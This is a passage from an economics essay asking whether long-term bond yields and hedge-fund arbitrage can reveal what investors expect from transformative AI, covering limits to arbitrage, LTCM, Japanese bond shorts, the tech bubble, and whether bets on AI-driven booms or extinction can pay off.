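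In the week of 13 November, the two-year Treasury yield rose by 0.35 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.26, as traders prepared for higher Fed rates. A fund that had only shorted long bonds made money that week, but one that had also bought two-year notes as a hedge lost money.

The last trade is designed to depend as little as possible on interest rates. A fund buys shares in companies that supply AI, such as chipmakers, and shorts an equal value of companies that AI might displace, so higher rates hurt one side and help the other. Choosing which companies to short is difficult. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the companies most exposed to ChatGPT outperformed the rest after its release, so a fund that had shorted them, expecting AI to hurt them, would have lost money.

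Funds that bet on AI by buying one share and shorting another may correct the prices of chipmakers without changing bond yields, because these trades don't add to the supply of bonds or reduce the demand for them. Bond yields could therefore stay too low even while funds that believe they are too low trade actively on AI.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

Chow and colleagues estimated that "easily $1 trillion" was at stake in Treasuries alone if markets were wrong about AI. Private investors then held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, with an average duration of about 4 years. In their model, Cotra's dates implied a rise in yields of about three percentage points. If yields rose that much at all maturities, holders would lose 12%, or $2.04 trillion. But they assumed that yields would rise only on bonds maturing in more than ten years. Those bonds account for 55% of the market's sensitivity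 to interest rates, so the loss falls to $1.12 trillion, which they rounded to $1 trillion.

They call it an order-of-magnitude estimate and note that it omits the curvature of bond prices, among other things. With curvature included, if the long bonds have an average duration of 16, a three-point rise lowers their price by about 38% instead of 48%, and the loss is $0.9 trillion. The debt has also grown since then. If private investors hold three quarters of today's $31.8 trillion and the other proportions haven't changed, the same calculation gives $1.6 trillion.

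The calculation measures what bondholders would lose, but funds could not collect all of it. Most of the holders' loss would be a gain for the government, which would owe the same payments when money was worth more. Short sellers gain only on the bonds they have sold. The AI funds with 5% of capacity were short 14% of the market, so on $1 trillion they would make about $130 billion if the rate eventually rose from 2.65% to 5.5%.

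Chow and colleagues doubted that skilled traders would leave billions of dollars untouched, and $130 billion is still a huge prize. But a single fund has to weigh its own gain against the cost of research. In the sizing example, the fund with $1 billion gained $15 million a year after allowing for the risk. If good research on AI costs $10 million a year, the trade is barely worth the effort. A fund half the size would gain $7.5 million, less than the research costs, and should do something else.

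### Why prices leave something out

Grossman and Stiglitz turned this reasoning into a general argument. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, since reading the price would be free and just as good. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect none of its findings, and anyone who paid for some could profit. Neither situation can last. When information costs money, prices have to be wrong by enough that the people who collect it can recover their costs by trading.

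In their model, research reveals part of an asset's future return and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who do no research try to work out from the price what the informed traders know. They can't do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also changes at random, and a low price may mean either bad news or extra supply. More traders pay for research until the last one gains nothing by it. At that point

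$$1-R^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price reveals, $c$ is the cost of research, and $n$ is the variance that research can explain divided by the variance it can't. The amount of random supply doesn't appear in the formula. More of it makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

With funds of $1 billion, $a$ at 3 divided by that capital and research at $10 million, the formula gives the following.

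| Share of the bond's variance that research can explain | Share of that knowledge in the price |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 5% | none, because nobody pays for it |

Research on AI probably belongs near the bottom of this table for any one year of bond trading. The fund in the example expected AI to move the bond by 6% in a year when the standard deviation was 20%, so its research explained roughly a tenth of the variance. Inflation, government borrowing and the Fed mattered much more. If yields are too low because AI is still some years off, the yearly gain from knowing this could be too small to attract many researchers. If AI's capabilities rose sharply, research would explain more of the year's movement, and the price could go from reflecting almost none of the information to reflecting most of it.

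The model overstates how much investors can learn from prices about transformative AI. Its uninformed traders can interpret the price because they have seen the same asset many times and know how its price relates to its later return. Nobody has seen how bond yields behave before transformative AI, so investors who noticed real yields rising in the autumn of 2026 had no earlier case to compare them with.

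## Why might funds leave a mispricing in place?

A hedge fund can be right that long-term real yields are too low because other investors underestimate transformative AI, and still lose all its money shorting long bonds or earn too little to justify the trade. The sizing rule in the last section covered only the trade's ordinary risk. Lenders, clients and rival funds can each stop a fund from acting on a correct view.

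### Borrowed money

A fund with $100 of capital shorts $500 of bonds with a duration of 20. If yields fall by one percentage point, the bonds gain about 20%, so buying them back costs $600 and the fund has nothing left. Even if yields rise by three points the following year, the fund has no capital left to profit from the rise.

The curvature of bond prices makes this worse. The table uses the inflation-linked bond from the last section, which has 30 years to run and yields 2.5%, and leaves out the yearly cost of holding the position.

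| Short position | Gain if the yield rises by three points | Fall in the yield that wipes the fund out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to capital | 44% | 3.1 points |
| Twice capital | 87% | 1.8 points |
| Five times capital | 218% | 0.85 points |
| Ten times capital | 436% | 0.45 points |

In practice, a fund can run into trouble earlier, because the bond lender requires a deposit as security and asks for more when the price rises (a margin call). A fund that can't pay has to buy the bonds back immediately, at the high price.

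Falls of this size do happen. The American 30-year real yield was above 1% in late 2018 and below zero by the summer of 2020. A fund that had shorted five times its capital in 2018 would have failed before November 2026, when the yield was 3.19%.

### The cost of waiting

A fund can avoid ruin by borrowing less, but then it needs the gain to come soon. Chow and colleagues calculated a 60% gain for a three-point rise in yields. If that gain takes two years, it is 26% a year on top of the interest the fund earns on its own cash, which is an excellent return. If it takes fifteen years, it is about 3% a year, and a 2% yearly management fee would take most of that.

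Holding a short position usually costs money too, because the coupons owed to the lender are higher than the interest on the cash from the sale. Traders call this negative carry. If the bond pays 5.5% and cash pays 4%, the position costs 1.5% of its value a year. That adds up to 3% over two years and 22.5% over fifteen, which is more than a third of the 60% gain. If the bond has a duration of 20, its yield has to rise by 0.075 percentage points a year for the fund to break even.

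Carry can be a gain. In 2023 short-term American interest rates were higher than long-term ones, so short sellers of long Treasuries earned money while they waited for prices to fall.

Short sellers may also have to pay a fee to borrow the asset. A reader of the 2023 essay looked into shorting LTPZ, the long-dated TIPS fund, and found a broker charging between 4% and 6.44% a year to lend the shares. At 4%, fifteen years of fees would use up the whole 60%. Large hedge funds can usually borrow ordinary Treasuries for far less.

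### Prices that move further from value

Yields that are already too low could fall further on new information, such as signs of a recession. But *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that a short seller faces risk even when no news about the asset can ever arrive.

Their model has two assets that pay exactly the same income, $r$, forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time, so its price is always $1. The second exists in a fixed amount, and its price depends on what people will pay. Some investors are rational. The others are noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs as though they were information. They misjudge next period's price by an amount $e_t$ that changes unpredictably. Everyone buys when young and has to sell one period later, so even rational investors care about what the next generation of noise traders will believe.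 The price of the second asset is

$$P_t=1+\frac{m(e_t-\bar e)}{1+r}+\frac{m\bar e}{r}-\frac{a\,m^2s^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

where $m$ is the share of noise traders, $\bar e$ and $s^2$ are the average and variance of their error, and $a$ is everyone's risk aversion. The 1 is the fundamental value. The next two terms are the effects of the noise traders' current mood and of their average optimism. The last term is a discount that investors demand because the mood may change before they sell.

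De Long and colleagues had shares in mind, but their model also fits a long bond and short-term lending. Suppose half of investors are noise traders who overestimate the bond's price by 2 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and that $r$ is 5% and $a$ is 3. The bond is worth $1 but costs $1.06 on average. The rational investors know this and short it, but each sells only about half a bond, because they gain roughly 0.3 cents a year on each bond sold while the price typically moves by about 5 cents. In this example, the bond stays overpriced indefinitely.

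Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that mistaken traders lose money and so lose their influence. In the example they do lose, but very slowly. If they were half as optimistic, the bond would cost 96 cents, less than it is worth, because the discount for risk would outweigh their optimism. The mistaken traders would then own most of the bonds and earn more than the rational investors.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that rational investors have short horizons. A real Treasury bond repays a known amount on a known date, so mistaken buyers can misprice it only until then. An investor who could hold a short position for 30 years and meet every margin call could ignore those buyers' changing opinions. Hedge funds can rarely do that, partly because most of the money they invest belongs to other people.

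### Clients who leave after a loss

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that looks riskless. A contract to deliver certain German government bonds costs DM240,000 in London and an identical one costs DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits a total of DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange there demands another DM5,000, although the profit at delivery is still certain. An arbitrageur who doesn't have the money has to close the trade at a loss.

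Most arbitrageurs would need their clients' help at that point. But clients see only that the fund has lost money, and they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or unskilled. Managers keep their strategies secret to stop rivals copying them, and telling clients more might not help because they would struggle to judge the strategy. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that clients can be rational to withdraw money after a loss, even though the trade has just become more attractive.

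They represent this with a simple rule. If a fund starts with $F_1$ and earns a return of $R$, the money it manages afterwards is

$$F_2=F_1(1+\alpha R)$$

If $\alpha=1$, the fund keeps its gains and losses. If $\alpha$ is larger, clients add money after good results and withdraw it after bad ones.

The fund in the last section had $1 billion and a $500 million short position in the bond yielding 2.5%, which it thought should yield 5.5%. Suppose the yield falls to 1.5%. The bond's price rises by 24%, so the fund loses $120 million, or 12% of its capital, and its short position is now worth $620 million. The gap to 5.5% has grown from three percentage points to four. Under the same sizing rule, the fund should now short bonds worth about 70% of its capital.

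| Clients' response | Capital after the loss | Position under the sizing rule | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha=1$) | $880 million | about $620 million | Keeps its position |
| Withdrawals ($\alpha=3$) | $640 million | about $450 million | Buys back about $170 million of bonds |

When clients withdraw money, the fund has to buy back bonds that it thinks are more overpriced than ever. Other funds with the same trade lose clients in the same weeks and also buy, which pushes the price up further. A manager who foresees this will take a smaller position from the start, so the fear of withdrawals weakens arbitrage even when nobody withdraws money.

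Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found in 1997 that clients withdraw money from mutual funds after poor results. A 2002 study by Vikas Agarwal, Naveen Daniel and Narayan Naik found similar behaviour among hedge fund clients, even though many hedge funds restrict when clients can leave. Withdrawals would be smaller from a fund whose clients had invested because they expected transformative AI. They would already know why the fund was short of bonds, and would learn little about the manager from a fall in yields.

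### Funds that wait for one another

A fund might also expect an overpriced asset to fall and still prefer to own it for now. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier modelled this in 2002 and 2003. In their model, no single fund is big enough to bring down an overpriced market. The price falls only when enough funds sell, and each fund is unsure when the others will. A fund that sells too early misses further gains, so it may do better to hold the asset and try to sell shortly before the rest.

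Long bonds give a fund a reason to wait even if their price isn't rising. Suppose they pay 1.5 points more than cash, and they will lose 45% of their value when enough investors take transformative AI seriously. If the chance of that happening this year is $h$, owning the bonds instead of cash gains, on average,

$$(1-h)\times1.5\%-h\times45\%$$

which is positive as long as $h$ is below about 3%. So a fund that was certain of the eventual crash, but thought it unlikely to come this year, would expect to make money by owning the bonds. Its purchases would push yields down, even though it agreed with the short sellers about what the bonds were worth. (A cautious fund would want a lower chance than 3%, since a loss of 45% hurts much more than thirty gains of 1.5% help.)

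The model leaves out persuasion, even though one well-argued public report could bring many funds into the market at once. But a fund that is still building its position has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known failure of arbitrage, that of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), came a year after Shleifer and Vishny's article. LTCM's partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had won the Nobel prize in economics. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. Such gaps are usually small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to earn a worthwhile return. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and $125 billion of debt, so a loss of less than 4% on its assets would have wiped out its capital.

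Russia defaulted on its debt that August. Frightened investors sold risky assets and bought the safest ones, and gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow became wider. The fund lost $1.9 billion in a month. In September the New York Fed brought together a group of banks, 14 of which put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They closed its positions over the following year or so and made a profit, which suggests that many of the trades would have paid off if LTCM had been able to hold them.

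Leverage was the main cause of this. Withdrawals played little part, because LTCM's clients had agreed to leave their money in for long periods. But LTCM's attempt to raise new money in September fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument well. The fund told investors that its opportunities were among the best it had ever seen, but few wanted to invest.

A fund shorting long Treasuries would face a similar danger, because investors often buy Treasuries in a panic. It would lose money for reasons unrelated to AI, when its lenders were most nervous. Unlike LTCM, it would also have no close substitute for the asset it had sold. The price difference between two similar bonds has to disappear eventually, but nothing forces the general level of real yields to reach 5.5% by any date.

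### Shorting Japan

From the late 1990s, foreign hedge funds repeatedly shorted Japanese government bonds. They argued that a government with so much debt couldn't keep selling ten-year bonds at yields below 2%. They lost money so often that traders called the bet "the widow-maker".

In early 2002 the ten-year Japanese government bond yield was about 1.5%, and by June 2003 it was below 0.5%. A fund with a short position five times its capital would have lost about half its capital on the change in price. It would have lost roughly another 7% of its capital a year on carry, since Japanese cash paid almost nothing. By September 2003 the yield was back at about 1.5%, so the fund would have recovered most of its loss if it had not closed its position in June. Ten-year yields fell below zero in 2016 and did not rise to the levels the first short sellers had expected until the 2020s.

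The investors who shorted Japanese government bonds may have been wrong about their value, in which case the trade is not an example of the limits to arbitrage. Japanese consumer prices were about the same in 2020 as in 2000, and the economy grew slowly in between. Someone who bought ten-year bonds at a 1.5% yield in 2002 got a reasonable real return with very little risk. The Ramsey rule implies that a slow-growing country should have low real yields. High yields in the 2020s don't show that the yields of 2002 were too low.

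The short sellers could not easily have learned this from their losses. A fund that is early loses money in the same way as one that is wrong, and managers can use the limits to arbitrage as an excuse in both cases. Anyone who shorts bonds because of AI would have the same difficulty, possibly for a decade or more.

### Hedge funds in the internet boom

LTCM and the Japanese short sellers traded towards what they thought was the right price, but Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds as a group did the opposite with technology shares between 1998 and 2000.

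"Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble" examines the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large investors in American shares must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It defines technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked, these companies made up 21% of the stock market's value but 31% of the hedge funds' holdings. The funds had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in a single quarter in 1999, shortly before the last surge in prices.

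The reports leave out short positions, so the funds might have been hedging. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel measured how closely hedge funds' monthly returns followed technology shares. Funds of nearly every style gained when technology shares beat the market, and only funds that specialised in short selling lost. The funds did use short positions, but mainly against the market as a whole.

The managers do not seem to have believed the prices were justified, either. They tended to cut their holdings of individual companies before those shares collapsed and move into others that were still rising. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but their other holdings had no such advantage. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) also found that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers among institutions. When prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold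 heavily while individuals bought faster than before. Both results fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

Betting against the technology boom was risky even for well-known managers. In early 1999, Soros Fund Management predicted the end of the boom, and its chief investment officer later admitted that this had been too early. Tiger Management, which had the smallest technology holdings of the large funds, was right about technology shares, but it had been losing clients and failed before prices fell, in the way Shleifer and Vishny had described.

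Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work closer to a clinical study than a formal test, and the funds owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so they could not have stopped the boom alone. The technology boom is also a better comparison for today's AI companies than for government bonds. Technology shares had doubled within months, which gave funds a strong reason to own them. Long bonds have lost value since 2021, so a fund that expects a crash has much less to gain by holding them in the meantime.

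### Do bond traders think about AI timelines?

All these models assume that some investors know the price is wrong. Several readers of the 2023 essay made a more basic objection, that bond traders don't think about transformative AI when they price bonds. One argued that prices only combine what traders have thought about. If you could read trading firms' internal messages, he suggested, you would find nothing about how the arrival date of AI affects interest rates. A low yield would then be no evidence about whether transformative AI was near, because traders had not considered it.

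Another reader replied that this amounts to rejecting the efficient market hypothesis for AI. It does, but that doesn't answer the objection. The hypothesis describes the result of competition among traders, so if no one is competing over AI timelines, there is no reason to expect markets to price them efficiently.

Chow and colleagues relied mainly on the potential for trillion-dollar profits. In their replies to readers, they added that the objection would apply to any attempt to beat the market, since anyone who tries believes they have noticed something others have missed and needs others to notice it eventually. They also named investors who were thinking about AI. Cathie Wood, who runs the asset manager Ark, expected general AI within 6 to 12 years and growth of 30% to 50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the belief that superintelligence would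 arrive by 2047.

These examples show that the idea was not a secret, but Wood and Son invest mainly in companies. Someone can expect a boom and put all their money into technology shares without considering what the boom would do to a 30-year bond. In 2023, one reader of the essay spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on short-term interest rates in December 2032, gradually lowering his price. He concluded that nobody was paying attention to the contract and eventually traded one for 2029 instead. This is one person's experience in an obscure market, but a view on interest rates in the 2030s ought to show up in distant contracts like these.

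The limits to arbitrage also make the potential profit a weaker reason for funds to pay attention to AI timelines. If a fund can expect to earn only 3% a year, with a risk of ruin along the way, ignoring them may be sensible. The limits could therefore cause the inattention without anyone being foolish.

The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Federal Reserve officials and large bond managers have since argued publicly about whether AI will raise or lower real rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases, which shouldn't happen if bond traders ignore AI, though the fall may be partly chance. But most of the public argument is about investment booms and an extra percentage point or so of growth. Traders could be thinking carefully about those possibilities while giving little thought to growth of 30% a year or extinction.

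### Which errors would last?

The limits to arbitrage matter most when a correction is slow. The table shows how much the fund would short at the start if it expected the yield to rise by three points at a steady pace. The calculation uses the same bond and sizing rule, and subtracts carry of 1.5% a year.

| Years for the yield to rise three points | Expected gain in the first year | Short position relative to capital |
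|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 10% | 0.8 times |
| 15 | 2.6% | 0.2 times |
| 30 | 0.6% | 0.05 times |

A fund that expects yields to correct within two years would take a position about ten times as large as one that expects them to correct within fifteen. The position depends on when yields change, not on when AI arrives. If a fund thinks other investors will recognise by 2028 that a boom is coming in the 2040s, it can trade now, but if it thinks they will notice only when growth takes off, it should wait. Markets can therefore misprice the distant future for years, even if several funds know about the error.

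Errors that funds can hedge should not last as long. If one Treasury bond became cheap relative to another of nearly the same maturity, funds could buy the cheap one and short the other without taking a view on AI. LTCM's failure shows that even these gaps can widen for some months in a crisis. De Long and colleagues point out that their result depends on mistakes that affect the whole market at once. If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, arbitrageurs could diversify away most of the risk by spreading their money across all of them. An error about the growth rate of the whole economy is the hardest kind to diversify away.

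The limits also let bond prices stay too high more easily than too low. A fund that thinks yields are too high can buy bonds with its own money, collect the coupons and wait, with no lender to demand more cash. A fund that thinks yields are too low has to borrow, pay the carry and risk margin calls. Bond prices would be too high if the market were underestimating transformative AI.

However, these obstacles hardly affect investors who already own the bonds. A pension fund that came to expect a boom could sell its 30-year bonds and buy two-year ones. It would give up some income but need no leverage and face no margin calls. Private investors own most of the Treasury market, so if even a tenth of them did this, they would move far more money than hedge funds could short. The limits to arbitrage can explain why a few informed funds fail to correct the error, but yields would stay several points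 too low only if most of these owners were also unaware of it, unconvinced by it, or bound by rules to hold long bonds regardless of their views.

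## Can a bet on transformative AI pay off?

A fund with any slow-moving view, such as a forecast of Japanese inflation, would face the obstacles in the last section. A bet on transformative AI may also pay off only when the winner is dead, or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. In that case, even a fund with perfect information, loyal clients and unlimited credit might have no reason to correct the price.

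### What is a dollar worth after AI arrives?

Whether a bet on transformative AI can pay off depends on which kind of AI arrives and who owns the dollar. Assuming log utility ($\sigma=1$), the table shows the value of a dollar after arrival as a multiple of its value just before.

| Outcome | Owner of the dollar | One year after | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Anyone | 0 | 0 |
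| Boom that everyone shares | Anyone, with spending up 30% a year | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Boom with unequal gains | Shareholder, with spending up 50% a year | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Boom with unequal gains | Worker whose spending halves and stays there | 2 | 2 |

Extinction would make money worthless at once, but a shared boom would take years to do so unless abundance came overnight. New products could slow the loss further. In a discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one contributor accepted this but guessed that an extra dollar would still matter less after growth accelerated, and that most investors would expect it to.

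For a worker who expects to lose half their income, winnings from a bet on AI would be worth twice as much as the same money today. Chow and colleagues consider only extinction and rapid growth, so they leave this outcome out.

### The case that informed investors will not bet

One critic made the objection in the comments on Chow and colleagues' 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis), and expanded it that April in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He granted, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI means either extinction or growth that everyone shares, and then reasoned as follows.

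1. Money is worth far less after either outcome, so an informed investor cares little about profits that come after AI does.
2. Interest rates can rise before AI arrives in two ways. Many people can decide to save less, or a few informed investors can bet on a rise.
3. Saving less moves the rate only if a crowd does it. The critic puts the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more and yearly saving at a quarter to a third of world GDP. An informed investor will sensibly spend more, but even a billionaire's extra spending is too small to matter.
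4. A bet on higher rates pays in time only if the crowd changes its mind in time. It is therefore a bet on what ordinary savers will believe, and someone can expect AI soon without expecting savers to notice.
5. Informed investors therefore don't bet, and interest rates are closer to a survey of well-off savers than to a survey of experts.

The arithmetic in the third step is sound. The critic thinks tens of millions of people would have to save less. If 30 million people each saved $20,000 less in a year, their combined saving would fall by $600 billion, or about 2% of the world's yearly saving.

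The survey in the fifth step would have to weight answers by wealth, since the wealthy own most bonds. Prices can also move with very little trading if most owners change their minds at once, so the rate could jump before anyone cuts spending. But neither point helps an informed minority, and the critic's argument is mainly about them.

To defend the fourth step, he imagines a machine that pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner would have no use for the money by then, so nobody would buy the machine the day before the payout. Nobody would buy it the day before that either, since there would be no one to sell it to, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present.

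### A boom pays the short seller directly

The machine is worthless if AI causes extinction, but not if AI causes growth of 30% a year. The day after such a boom begins, people are only about 0.07% richer than the day before, so $100 is worth almost as much to them as it was then.

Interest rates would move much faster than spending. Suppose a fund has shorted $100 of the 30-year inflation-linked bond that yields 2.5%. If the boom begins and investors recognise it, the Ramsey rule with $\sigma=1$ gives a real rate of 31%, and the bond falls to about $8. The fund gains $92 while a dollar is still worth nearly as much as before. The trade pays off even if no other investors believed in AI beforehand, because the boom itself moves the rate.

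If the chance of such a boom is 2% a year, the position gains an average of $1.84 a year, compared with the $1.50 carry assumed in the last section. The margin is thin and the risk is large. But someone would pay for the position the day before the boom, so someone else would pay for it the day before that, and the critic's chain of reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion.

If money will stay useful, the critic can fairly reply that savers have no reason to save less, so interest rates shouldn't rise in the first place. A gradual boom avoids this dilemma because the interest rate depends on how fast a dollar's value to savers will fall, while the payoff depends on how far it has already fallen. At the start of a boom, that value is falling quickly but has barely fallen yet, so interest rates can rise while the payoff is still useful.

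The trade still needs markets and courts to function for a year or so into the boom. Investors might also take some months to recognise the boom, but a dollar would keep more than three quarters of its value for a year.

A commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund, raised a different problem. If speculators pushed up long-term yields ten years before any boom, borrowing would fall and the economy would weaken. The Federal Reserve would then cut short-term rates and buy bonds until the speculators lost money. The Fed could probably do this for a while before a boom. During one, rates far below 31% would make people try to spend much more than the economy produced. Inflation would rise, and the Fed would have to let rates go up. (The same trader said that his market doesn't price events more than a year or two ahead, even when everyone knows the date.)

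Doubts about property rights are harder to answer. Some readers asked whether a company or government that controlled a very powerful AI would honour anyone's financial claims when it could take what it wanted. Another reader replied that whoever builds such an AI needs capital and talent first, so has good reason to promise investors a return. But the builder would have less reason to keep that promise once the AI worked.

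### Extinction pays only through other people's beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made the strongest comments on this case under *AGI and the EMH*. Informed traders usually move a price before an event because they expect to profit once everyone agrees that it happened, but nobody could collect that profit after extinction. He says people could all agree beforehand that an asteroid was approaching, but he doubts that everyone would agree two years ahead that AI was going to kill them.

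A short seller who expects extinction therefore needs other investors to become afraid while there is still time. Those who then join the trade need others to follow them, and the last to join never profit. If everyone knew the date, nobody would want to be last, so nobody would start. If the date is uncertain, each investor can hope that others will follow, and the trade becomes a bet on how opinion will spread.

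Someone who buys an underpriced bond can hold it to maturity and collect the payments even if no other investor ever agrees that it was underpriced. Chow and colleagues' reply that any attempt to beat the market depends on others noticing the error is therefore not quite true. A bet on extinction, however, has no such payments.

With the last section's carry of 1.5% a year and gain of 45%, the bet breaks even if the yearly chance of a change of opinion is about 3%. A chance of sudden extinction doesn't alter that figure, because extinction would end the bet, and the investor would neither pay further costs nor miss later gains.

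Chow and colleagues write that refusing to bet requires both belief in a sudden catastrophe that comes without warning and strong scepticism about markets. These numbers imply a weaker condition, since an investor can reasonably refuse if there is under a 3% chance each year that enough others will come to share their view.

The time left to spend the winnings matters less than one might think. If an investor who spends $100,000 a year gains $440,000 from the trade and spreads it evenly over the time left, the extra satisfaction under log utility is as follows for different amounts of time.

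| Time left before extinction | Spending per year | Extra satisfaction (ten years = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $144,000 | 100% |
| 5 years | $188,000 | 87% |
| 2 years | $320,000 | 64% |
| 1 year | $540,000 | 46% |
| 1 month | $448,000 in that month | 9% |

Winning a bet on transformative AI is worthwhile if the investor has two years to use the money, but not if he has only a month. A bigger problem is that the losses last longer than the gains. One commenter said he would rather have a 50% chance of being moderately wealthy for ten years than bet heavily for a 50% chance of being very rich for two years and a 50% chance of ten years in poverty.

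Professional investors have even less to gain. Yudkowsky argues that a trader who bets on extinction would not live to collect if right, and would be embarrassed and lose their job if wrong. A reader of Chow and colleagues' appendix on shares noted that trading firms reward analysts for working out which of two companies will do better. No client pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

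Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was right only about a catastrophe with no visible build-up. He thought it more likely that growth would speed up and dangers such as terrorism or wars involving AI would increase some time before any final disaster. Interest rates would probably rise during that period, and traders could profit from the rise. Low yields would then be some evidence against a dangerous build-up in the near future, but not against a sudden disaster.

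### Borrowing instead of waiting

Someone who expects to have no use for money later can try to get more of it now. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If the real interest rate is 0%, this person expects a $10 loan to cost $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. The person stops wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%, because the loan then costs $20 if humanity survives, or $10 on average.

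This strategy works even if nobody else changes their mind and even if a catastrophe comes suddenly. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who think markets underestimate AI should borrow in this way to fund AI safety research.

Like a borrower, a short seller receives money now and owes payments later, but the broker keeps the money as security. If short sellers could spend it, they would benefit immediately, and the objection that the payoff would be worthless would no longer apply.

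Commenters pointed out that nobody offers an individual a large unsecured loan with most of the repayment due in fifteen years, because most people who wanted one would default. If a loan is secured, the lender may demand early repayment when the collateral loses value. Student loans and fixed-rate mortgages come closest, but student loans must be spent on education and mortgages require a house.

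One reader was puzzled by the advice to spend everything now and also make a bet that pays later. The reply was that the two apply to different parts of a person's wealth. Someone who expects AI soon should first spend their savings faster, since that needs no lender. They should avoid holding the remaining savings in long-term bonds, and borrow only when the savings are gone.

The gain from spending more money sooner is small, even for someone who is very worried. Another reader considered a person with $5 million of savings and future income to spend over 50 years, who learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. At a real interest rate of 0%, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 a year throughout. This benefits her only as much as having 3% more to spend every year would. The gain would be smaller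 at a real rate of 3%.

People can easily forgo a gain that small. The Euler equation assumes they act on any gain, but many worried people may not change their savings plans. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence against widespread fear of extinction than the simple model implies.

A loan can also go badly wrong if the gains from AI are unequal. Suppose someone earning $100,000 a year borrows $100,000 at a real rate of 3% and owes a single payment of $181,000 after 20 years. Their income grows by 1.8% a year for ten years, and then transformative AI arrives.

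| After AI arrives | Debt compared with yearly income |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to repay |
| Shared boom with 30% growth | 0.1 times |
| Borrower's income halves and stays there | 3 times |

Doubts about whether contracts will be honored, by contrast, make borrowing more attractive. If AI ends property rights, the borrower has already spent the money, while a short seller's winnings are still with a broker.

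### Playing to your outs

Other critics deny that a risk of extinction is a reason to save less. One reader cited a principle from card games called "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as though it will be an ace, because otherwise nothing they do matters. The reader argued that people should likewise plan for the future in which humanity survives.

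His example is a woman who can have $1 million today if she hands over her $1.5 million holiday home in two days. There is an even chance that the world will end tomorrow. If the million is worth having either way, she gains $250,000 on average, because half the time she never gives up the house. But if the world ends, she won't have had time to enjoy the money. If it is therefore worth nothing to her in that case, she loses $500,000 half the time and gains nothing the other half, an average loss of $250,000.

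The second calculation seems right for a threat one day away. It is wrong for a threat ten years away, because she could enjoy most of the money before then. Unlike a card player, she cares about those years as well as the final result.

The principle may still describe how people behave. Many people save for their children, to feel secure, or out of habit, and might keep saving as if the future were certain. If everyone did, the risk of extinction would drop out of the Euler equation, and bond yields would be the same whether investors put that risk at 1% or 50%.

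### When wealth matters more afterwards

Some people expect to need money more than ever after AI arrives, whereas the worthless-payoff objection assumes that nobody will need it. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* thought that inequality might become permanent and returns on capital very high, which would make it a bad idea to spend freely before AI arrives. Others expected the rich to want to be a hundred times richer rather than twice as rich, for status or political power.

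*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) builds this motive into the model described earlier, in which households compete to own AI labour. Investors with this motive would most want bets that pay after transformative AI arrives, provided that courts still enforce ownership. They would want assets that become scarce, such as chipmakers' shares, data centres or land, but would have no particular reason to short bonds. Interest rates rise in Maresca's first model and fall in his second, so they could go either way. In the abstract of the second paper, reproduced by Marginal Revolution, he advises caution in treating long-term yields as a signal of what investors expect from AI.

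### Which prices can carry the signal?

An asset's price can reveal what informed investors believe about an outcome only if the asset pays them while the money is still useful. The table applies that test to four kinds of asset.

| Asset | Extinction | Shared boom | Unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | Only if most owners fear it and act on the fear | Yes, though arbitrage is weak | Direction unclear |
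| AI shares compared with other shares | No | Weakly, since every company may gain | Yes |
| Contract on future GDP growth | No | Yes | Partly, since it does not show who gains |
| Contract that pays after extinction | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

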